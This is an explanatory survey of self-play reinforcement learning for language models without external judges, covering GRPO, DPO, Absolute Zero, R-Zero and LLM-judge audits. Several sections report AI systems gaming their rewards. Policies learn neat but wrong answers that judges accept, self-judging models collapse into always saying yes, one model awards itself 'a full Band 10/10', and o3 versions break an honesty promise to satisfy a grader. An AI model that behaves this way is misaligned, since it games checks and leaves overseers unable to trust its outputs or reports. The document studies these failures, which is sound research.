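# Self-play for open-ended tasks without an external judge: intrinsic rewards, co-trained task writers and reward hacking

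## How language models train on tasks they write themselves

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the model is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a rule a *policy*. They train it by sampling answers, giving each one a number called the *reward*, and adjusting the model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more probable.

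In mathematics and programming, the training score can come from a *verifier*, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. A request for advice or a short story has many acceptable answers that no program can check, so a *judge* usually scores them instead. The judge is a second language model or a model trained on human ratings. Some training methods use a *preference pair* instead of a score, which is two answers to the same question with a label marking one as better.

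Training optimizes the judge's score, which only approximates quality. If a judge gives longer answers higher scores, the policy will drift toward long answers whether or not they are better. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving what its designers wanted it to measure.

People have usually supplied the questions for this kind of training, but good questions with known answers are expensive to write. *Self-play* avoids this expense by having models derived from the same starting model supply each other's tasks, opponents or feedback. Game-playing programs have long used this method. AlphaZero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who won, but open-ended tasks such as writing a letter have no comparable rules for deciding which of two attempts is better.

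### Learning from a group of answers: GRPO

Most of the self-play systems discussed here update their models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. To decide whether a reward is good or bad, a training method needs some baseline to compare it with. The older standard method, PPO, commonly trains a second network to predict the baseline, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that this network is often about as large as the policy itself. GRPO needs no such network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's own average:

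$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$, its *advantage*, says how strongly and in which direction to push.

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and a verifier scores the answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both ½. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of the first and fourth answers and lowers that of the other two. It applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so a muddled step in a correct solution is reinforced too. If three answers had been right, each would have received about +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group.

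GRPO keeps its updates small in two ways. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the answer was sampled, and once this ratio passes a set limit in the direction the reward favours, the reward no longer pushes that token's probability further. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model, though some later systems omit it.

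### Learning from pairs: DPO

Preference pairs need a different treatment, because "better than" is not yet a number. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden quality score $r$ and that the chance of answer 1 beating answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

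The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of ½, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88.

One could fit a reward model to such comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single step suffices. For the usual objective, which is to raise reward while paying a penalty for drift, the best policy and the reward determine each other up to a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when one subtracts two scores. The result is the DPO loss:

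$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training. The score $s(y)$ serves as the quality score. Its difference of logarithms measures how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the frozen copy. The constant $\beta$ scales this difference and so controls how close the policy stays to the frozen copy. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two answers' scores into the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen answer wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs by $\mathbb{E}$, so a pair adds little to the loss when its probability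 is near 1.

At the start the two models are identical, both scores are zero, and the chance is ½. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The weight on each update starts at ½ and shrinks as the policy comes to order the pair correctly, falling to about 0.12 once the gap between the scores reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The label can come from a person, a judge, or a rule about how the model produced the two answers.

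### The loop, with a program as referee

Self-play adds an earlier step in which a model writes the tasks. A *proposer* writes them, a filter removes broken ones, a *generator* attempts each remaining task several times, and a check turns the attempts into rewards. Both roles then learn, with the generator's reward based on its answers and the proposer's on how well the generator did, so the tasks can shift as the generator improves.

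*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds the loop around a Python interpreter, with one model playing both roles under different prompts. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The generator may have to predict the 7 from the program and the 3, find an input that makes the program output 7, or write the program from several input–output pairs and a short description. A program it writes must also work on pairs the generator has not seen.

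For the prediction and input-finding tasks, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The interpreter runs them to produce the output, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A proposed program must run without error, use no packages from a list of risky ones, and return the same output on two separate runs. For a valid program, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the generator's success rate, or zero if the generator always or never succeeds. This favours tasks that the generator can solve but rarely does. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, while four in eight gives only 0.5.

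The loop began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. A comparison on the plain 7B model suggests that training the proposer was not the main source of the gains. That model rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method. It still reached 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the generator and prompted the proposer without training it.

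### The loop, with a vote as referee

An interpreter can check only what one can run. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dropped it and let the generator's own answers stand in for the truth. They start two separate models from the same base and train them in turn. The proposer writes a mathematics question, the generator answers it ten times, and the most common final answer becomes the *pseudo-answer*. Let $\hat p$ be the share of the ten that agree with it. The proposer earns

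$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward peaks when half the answers agree. If six of ten attempts give 12 and the rest scatter, the proposer earns 0.8 before the penalty.

The proposer now stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and the generator trains on them using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-answer and 0 otherwise. In the results tables, the Qwen3-4B base model rises from 42.57 to 49.93 on mathematics and from 26.34 to 31.15 on general reasoning. The gains reported in the abstract are somewhat different, at 6.49 and 7.54 points.

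$\hat p$ measures agreement among the generator's attempts, not its success rate, although the paper calls it "empirical accuracy". If five of ten attempts share the same mistake, the proposer earns the maximum reward and the generator then trains toward the mistake. Votes also split on ambiguous questions. Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-answers against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% were right in the first round and 63% in the third. With enough further rounds, performance collapsed. A version with one shared model did worse, and its pseudo-answers were less accurate from the first round on. Absolute Zero works with one model, perhaps because its interpreter catches errors that the two roles share.

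A later paper, *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), argues that this reward measures only the generator's uncertainty, which may not reflect what the generator would learn from the task. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for disagreement among several generators.

### Why half-solved tasks teach most

The case for aiming at one half rests on a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the generator solves a task, and let the advantage be simply the reward minus its average, $p$. A correct answer then gets a push of $1-p$ and a wrong one a push of $-p$. The average squared push is

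$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

which is also the variance of the reward. It is zero when the generator always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at ¼ when $p$ is ½. *LearnAlign* (2025) puts the same product in plain terms: $p$ is how often the model stumbles on a correct answer to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room left to improve.

| Success rate $p$ (for R-Zero, agreement) | $p(1-p)$ | Absolute Zero's proposer reward | R-Zero's proposer reward | Chance that four answers all get the same mark |
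|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on improvement per update that is proportional to $p(1-p)$, but points out that GRPO removes this dependence by dividing by the standard deviation. In the worked group, for example, the squared advantages average exactly 1 whether two or three of the four answers are right. Under GRPO, half-solved tasks keep only the benefit shown in the last column of the table. They seldom produce a group in which every answer gets the same mark, and such groups are wasted.

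R-Zero's own justification comes from *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which states that the distance between the current policy and the best one reachable under the drift penalty is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$. This bound fails at $p=½$ and $\beta=1$, where it gives 0.125 but the exact distance is 0.120. It is still a decent approximation, and the experiments do not depend on it. Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2 points for a 3B model and 4.5 for a 7B one. Foster and colleagues got a smaller gain with GRPO, from 35.5% to 37.1%, by favouring questions with high $p(1-p)$.

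The rule is useful, but $p$ measures the success rate at only one point in training. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) followed 2,048 mathematics tasks through twenty passes of training. Among tasks with similar starting success rates, some improved steadily while others stayed flat or got worse. Training on only the 41% of tasks that had responded well matched the accuracy of the full set in 3.6 times fewer steps. Which tasks teach the most also depends on how learning is measured. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), easier examples produced most of the gain in reward, while harder ones widened the range of problems the model could solve at least once in 128 tries.

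### Letters and explanations

Neither Absolute Zero nor R-Zero can train on a request such as writing a letter of resignation. Absolute Zero can't because there is nothing to execute. In R-Zero, ten attempts yield ten different letters, so the largest group of matching answers has one member, $\hat p$ is 0.1, and the proposer earns 0.2 for this and every similar request. The filter requires at least three matching answers, so it discards all these requests.

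Voting still fails when it compares meanings instead of exact wording. Nearly every resignation letter will state that the writer is leaving, so agreement goes to 1 and the reward to zero. Neither comparison captures what makes one letter better than another, such as tact toward a manager or how much it reveals about the reasons for leaving. Explaining inflation to a beginner poses the same problem, because ten versions may all be accurate while only two make sense to someone who has never met the word.

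Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit tasks such as creative writing and dialogue. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the tasks, which often have no single correct answer to match and no rule for checking a response. This is why researchers often use a judge.

### What "zero data" means

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both have "zero data" in their titles because their training loops receive no new questions or answers from outside. But both start from models that had already learned from enormous quantities of human text. Absolute Zero uses Qwen2.5 and Llama models, and R-Zero uses Qwen3 and a Llama derivative.

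People also designed the loop. They chose Python and the types of task for Absolute Zero, and they wrote R-Zero's proposer prompt, which asks for competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about the label "human-free". In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use "self" even for loops with outside verifiers and reward models, so long as they run without continuous human supervision. What the loop inherits from its starting model also seems to matter in practice. Zhao and colleagues report gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only 3.2 for the weaker Llama model.

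### Four candidates for the judge's place

Researchers disagree about what should replace an external judge on open-ended tasks. Some think the model's own probabilities are enough. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a proposer when its hint lowers the probability that the generator assigns to its own unaided answer, and Hint-δ measures this drop. Others would give one part of the system material that the answering model cannot see and derive the reward from that difference. A third group thinks a judge is still necessary and would train it alongside the proposer and the generator, as in *J-Zero* (2026). A fourth group considers the choice of reward less important than a strict *data gate*, a rule that decides which proposed tasks enter the training pool.

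## What goes wrong when a language model is the judge

Critics argue that a policy can exploit a language-model judge by finding bad answers that get high scores. They also argue that the judge limits what the policy can learn, because training cannot reward differences that the judge fails to detect.

A judge can fail to tell better responses from worse ones, or the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors, and either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a judge gives 7 out of 10 to both a tactful resignation letter and a blunt one. GRPO then assigns both letters the same advantage, and DPO has no pair to train on. The policy hasn't exploited the judge, but these scores won't train it to be tactful, however long training runs. A different judge might correctly rank every letter the policy writes today, but make mistakes after training has moved the policy toward a kind of letter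 that the judge can't rank reliably.

### From reward models to self-play

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured exploitation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid paying for human ratings, they treated one large reward model as the true measure of quality and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized a policy against a small model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose for a time and then fell. When they optimized by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

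$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Specifically, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, even though the small model's score is higher than ever by then.

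Yuan, Pang and colleagues dropped the separate reward model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters answered each prompt several times, scored its own answers out of five, and trained with DPO on its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Two rounds of this raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where another language model picks the better of two answers. Its answers also more than doubled in length, so some of that gain may come from a bias toward long answers in the model's own scoring, the benchmark's judge, or both.

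*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added a proposer, which writes the requests. One 3-billion-parameter Llama model acts as both the proposer and the generator, which answers the requests, and a separate reward model scores the answers. The proposer's reward is the negative of the generator's average score, so it keeps growing as the requests become impossible to answer well, whereas R-Zero's reward peaks when half the answers agree. After 1,000 training steps, the proposer was writing requests for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres with a single 12-litre scuba tank.

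In some runs the game decayed into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the generator began answering most requests in Python, even where code was clearly no help. To stop this, they added a frozen copy of the starting model as a second judge, which scored each exchange on seven yes/no criteria, such as whether the request was clear and the answer concise. Both roles received this score as extra reward, and training could then continue more or less indefinitely. They also switched to a newer reward model, because higher scores from the old one had not led to better benchmark results.

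The final system won 40.6% of its comparisons with the starting model, about the same as the 40.9% for ordinary GRPO on an existing set of requests. (The starting model wins only about a third of comparisons with itself, because ties count separately.) Kuba and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that, without a verifier, the quality of the reward model's judgement limits how well their method can perform.

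### An audit with a hidden answer key

A reply in Python to a question about schools is easy to spot, but subtler failures are hard to count on open-ended requests because there is no answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) therefore ran a judge-based loop on problems with known answers, and used those answers only to audit the results.

The training questions come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Zhou deliberately held its accuracy down to 21% by requiring a fixed reply format and switching off extended reasoning, so that the judge would have plenty of wrong answers to accept or reject. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 questions four times each and marked its own answers without seeing a reference solution. Zhou used DPO to train the model on preference pairs, each made up of an answer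 it had accepted and one it had rejected.

Before training, the judge accepted 72% of the answers to the 1,319 test questions. After training it accepted 94%, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Accuracy was 20.9% before and 20.2% after.

A more lenient judge could have produced the same numbers, so Zhou also froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The answers themselves had become more convincing, though not because they were longer. The wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average than those accepted before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

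When the reward was the judge's approval, the judge's pass rate rose by 14 points and true accuracy stayed flat. A control run also used DPO on the same data but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. Its accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO.

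### The arithmetic of the gap

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy. Let $f$ be the judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The accepted answers consist of the correct ones that the judge lets through and the wrong ones that it lets through, so the pass rate is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

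$$p - a = (1-a)f - am.$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507. After training, the first of the three runs had $f = 0.906$ and $m = 0.035$. With the average accuracy of 0.202, these values give a gap of about 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.735. More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted most wrong answers. Self-play added the remaining 0.23.

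The gap cannot exceed $1-a$, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of the answers ($f \le 1$). Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but it is true by definition. The more interesting result is that the gap came close to this limit, reaching 0.735 out of a possible 0.791 for the 4B model and 0.620 out of 0.680 for the 8B model.

The formula also explains why a capable policy shows little inflation. When Zhou let the 4B model reason at length on a harder variant of the same questions, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the model gave few of them. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the gap was slightly negative. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable, since the same judge could fail badly on questions that the policy usually gets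 wrong.

### Other judges accept the same errors

If the policy had only found a quirk of one judge, a second judge from another developer should catch the mistakes. Zhou tested this by giving the 4B model's answers to other judges that were not used in training. The table shows the first run. Discrimination is the share of correct answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a judge that accepts answers at random scores zero.

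| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Requiring three judges from different model families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in the mildest of the three runs, and 65% on average. If the judges had erred independently, their individual error rates would have let through 47% in the first run, so most of the failure comes from how lenient each judge had become separately. For the answers from before training, the same calculation gives 24%, but the actual figure was 44%, so the judges were already making many of the same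 mistakes before self-play began.

Training the policy against all three judges at once made the problem worse and left accuracy unchanged. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14B judge not used in the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou explains this with a model in which all judges respond to the same signal, how plausible an answer looks, and are more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is. Once a wrong answer is plausible enough that each judge is almost certain to accept it, a majority vote or a rule requiring unanimity will accept it too. The same is true of any rule in which extra "accept" votes can only make acceptance more likely. The argument assumes that the judges share this signal. It would not apply to a judge that rejected convincing errors for some unrelated reason, but none of the five judges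 in the table did so reliably.

The restricted answer format may have made the policy unnaturally error-prone, so Zhou also examined programs that a 1.7B Qwen3 model wrote with its normal reasoning, and checked them against hidden unit tests. Before any training, the model accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. Three judges together accepted 16%, which is 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

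### Making the judge answer first

Zhou reduced the judge's false-positive rate to 1.2% by making it write down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate, and accept the candidate only if the two matched. The judge did this with the candidate answer already in its prompt. When Zhou only told the judge to solve the problem before marking the answer and to reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

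Under this rule, a judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same error itself, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its overall error rate. The 4B judge solved 93% of these problems correctly, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. It was 71.9% when the judge was told to recompute the answer, which means the candidate was influencing its supposedly independent solution. Zhou calls this *anchoring*.

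Hiding the candidate until the judge has finished gives the same protection, and this version can also be used as a training reward. In three repeated runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed essentially flat, though the runs were short and even the exact-match control gained only about 3 points. The policy learned almost nothing from a reward that was almost impossible to exploit, which suggests that exploitability and failure to teach are separate problems.

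The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task. The 4B model could do so as a judge because it was free to reason, but as a policy it had to answer in the restricted format. Zhou tested weaker judges on programming problems without any training, by sampling 16 programs per problem and picking one that the judge accepted. With the 1.7B model as judge, the pass rate of the selected programs exceeded their true success rate by 59 points. Making that judge write its own solution first increased the excess to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step reduced the excess for an 8B judge from 38 points to 23, and a 14B judge did no better.

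Like R-Zero's vote, the remedy also requires answers that can be matched. If the task were to write a resignation letter, a judge that wrote its own first and accepted only matching letters would reject them all. Zhou suggests that the judge might instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work. With a rubric, the judge would still have to decide whether each letter meets the criteria, and anchoring could return at that step.

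The inflation doesn't always occur. Zhou repeated the loop with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. The effect was also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which judged its own answers more strictly from the start, than in Qwen3. In the Gemma runs, the remedy's success may be partly due to extra reasoning rather than to answering first, because the independent solver had 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge had 256.

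None of these experiments involves advice, explanation or creative writing. Those tasks have no hidden answer key to check the judge's verdicts against, so nobody can run the same audit on them.

### How a weak judge limits learning

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence on the other criticism, that a judge limits what a policy can learn. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Command R7B on requests with several explicit requirements. A language model turned each request into a *rubric*, a list of yes/no criteria. A judge then marked each criterion, and the reward was based on the fraction satisfied. If a request sets a number of bullet points, names a city to include and bans a word, an answer that meets only the first two requirements would score ⅔.

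A program can check every requirement in the training data. This let Dash and colleagues train with judges of different quality and measure the results on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests whose requirements a program can also check. The starting model scored 73.9%. The table gives the scores after 200 training steps.

| Judge | Rubrics by the starting model | Rubrics by DeepSeek-R1 | The true requirements as rubrics |
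|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.0% | 84.0% | 86.6% |

The model reached 87.2% when a program replaced the judge. When the starting model was the judge, using rubrics from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, the trained model scored 73.8%, almost the same as before training, because the judge could not tell whether an answer met the rubrics.

If a rubric omits a requirement, the reward doesn't measure whether a response meets it, however good the judge is. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, replacing rubrics written by the starting model with ones written by DeepSeek-R1 improved results by 7.3 points.

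Breaking a request into items also makes some differences easier to detect. GPT-OSS-20B recognized only 48% of the answers that met every requirement when it judged each answer as a whole, but it recognized 87% of the requirements that had been met when it judged them one at a time. Averaging several verdicts also reduces random error. If the errors on $K$ items are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$. However, an answer that fails a requirement can still earn most of the reward. For example, a letter that is accurate and well organized but insulting could get two marks out of three, which is far too high.

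These results show that a better judge can raise the limit, but not where the limit lies. A frozen judge keeps the same blind spots throughout training, which is one argument for training it along with the proposer and the generator, as *J-Zero* does. Theories of where new ability could come from differ on whether training the judge as well is enough.

### When the judge and the generator share weights

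Using the same model to write answers and judge them avoids having to run a second model. In the experiments above, Dash and colleagues kept the judge fixed, so the policy could raise its reward only by changing its answers. When the two roles share weights, a training step can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient.

Dash and colleagues found that a model trained this way, with no safeguards, dropped from 73.9% to 55.1% on IFEval in 400 steps. They call the failure *always-yes collapse* because the judge eventually answers "yes" for nearly every item on every rubric. All answers in a GRPO group then get the same reward, so the generator has no signal to learn from.

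They give two causes. The judge has the same habits as the generator, so it tends to be most overconfident about the answers the generator produces most readily. The two also share weights, so training can raise the measured reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge's marks more generous, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

Their method, Soft-SVeRL, adds three safeguards:

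- The judge votes several times on each item, which reduces the noise in the reward.
- The model also trains as a judge on examples with known labels. Dash and colleagues then add its own recent answers to these examples. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% were. Training as a judge skips the items in between.
- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on answers that failed at least one item. It excludes answers that passed every item, so that it does not suppress clear successes.

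With labelled examples, three votes per item and a fairly heavy penalty, the model reached 74.8%. A lighter penalty raised this to 75.6%. The heavier penalty may also have discouraged correct "yes" votes, since an answer that fails one item often satisfies others. In further tests, adding the model's own recent answers gave 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three gave 77.0%.

The final gain was about 3 points, compared with 10 or 11 from 500 steps with a separate, stronger judge. Dash and colleagues ran the stabilized versions for only 100 steps, while the collapse happened over 400, so the safeguards may only delay it. The labelled examples also supply outside information about what counts as meeting a requirement. Soft-SVeRL trains without a separate judge, but it does not show that a model can keep its own judgement reliable without outside help.

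Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a model rate its own answers without giving it any criteria. The model, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, answered prompts mostly about itself, including questions about AI risk, its own feelings and moral dilemmas. After each answer it chose its own reward from 0 to 9, and Zhong trained it on these rewards with GRPO for 600 steps. The rating reply earned a reward only for containing a valid number, so training did not directly favour high ratings.

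The 60 runs started from the same model but produced somewhat different ones. Some models claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a Party loyalist and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always correctly identified itself as Qwen3.5, but afterwards some versions claimed to be Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China. One learned to praise its own reply as "a full Band 10/10", which is clearly reward hacking. Because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, small accidental differences in the ratings may have grown over each run. Zhong describes the work as a toy project and did not test most of the design choices, so it illustrates how a reward without a fixed standard can drift but provides little evidence about why.

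### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without representing that it is being scored, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including an arithmetic mistake that convinces the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model also changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards, which the paper calls *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

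To separate the grader's preferences from the developers', the researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model responds. If the first copy then puts completing the task above honesty more than the second does, the model is giving more weight to the grader than to its developers.

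Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

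In 14 coding tests of pure style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, later versions were also more inclined to follow the grader's supposed preference. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the balance between them changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating versions.

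The invented documents describe an automated code grader, so reward-seeking does not require a language-model judge, and replacing the judge with a verifier would not necessarily prevent it. However, reward-seeking would make a judge's mistakes more harmful, because a model that anticipates what its judge will approve can target the judge's weaknesses directly instead of finding them by chance.

It is unclear how common the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers.

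## The view that a model's own probabilities can replace the judge

A language model can compute the probability of any text, including text it didn't write. Some researchers use this probability as the reward, so no judge has to grade the answers. G-Zero applies this idea to open-ended tasks. Several earlier methods also reward probabilities, but they need a reference answer, which a dataset supplies as correct.

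### Rewards that need a reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) proposed the simplest of these methods, VeriFree. The model reasons about a question, and the method then puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer there. If the correct answer is 6 and the model, after its reasoning, gives "6" a probability of 0.7, the reward is 0.7. A verifier would give a reward of 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The two rewards have the same average as long as only one string counts as correct. VeriFree's reward is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which answer the model samples.

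This reward shrinks toward zero as answers get longer. A 200-token letter whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is too small to be useful as a reward. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score that the reference answer gets when the model skips its reasoning, so the reward measures how much the reasoning helped. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RLPR averaged 53.6% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 49.4% with VeriFree and 52.6% with a rule-based verifier.

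*NOVER* (2025) extends the approach to tasks such as story writing. Its reward favours the reasoning that gives the reference answer the lowest perplexity, a measure that falls as the model assigns the answer a higher probability. This training raised a 7B model's score on a story-writing benchmark from 24.2% to 50.8%, compared with 37.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

Reward hacking still occurred without a judge. When the reward consisted only of perplexity and a formatting rule, the model's reasoning sometimes became long and garbled. In other runs it was reduced to almost nothing, such as a single keyword naming the problem's subject. Training became stable only after the researchers regularly updated the copy of the model that computes the perplexity, added a reward for reasoning that was both shorter and better, and gave no reward for badly formatted output.

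Results on long answers are less encouraging. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, used these rewards to train 3B models on mathematical proofs and general instructions, with a reference answer for each. VeriFree's reward was so close to zero that the Llama model learned nothing from the proofs, and its perplexity stayed at 3.62. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability avoids this problem and lowered perplexity to 3.04, but so did fine-tuning the model to copy the reference proofs. The model's reasoning, which this reward was supposed to improve, shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note, however, that a related method overtook fine-tuning in a much longer run.

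All these rewards treat reasoning as better when it makes the reference answer more probable. The newer *GeneralThinker* (2026) also depends on a reference answer. To train on resignation letters, someone would have to supply a good example letter for every request, and reasoning that led to an equally good but different letter might receive very little reward.

### How Hint-δ works

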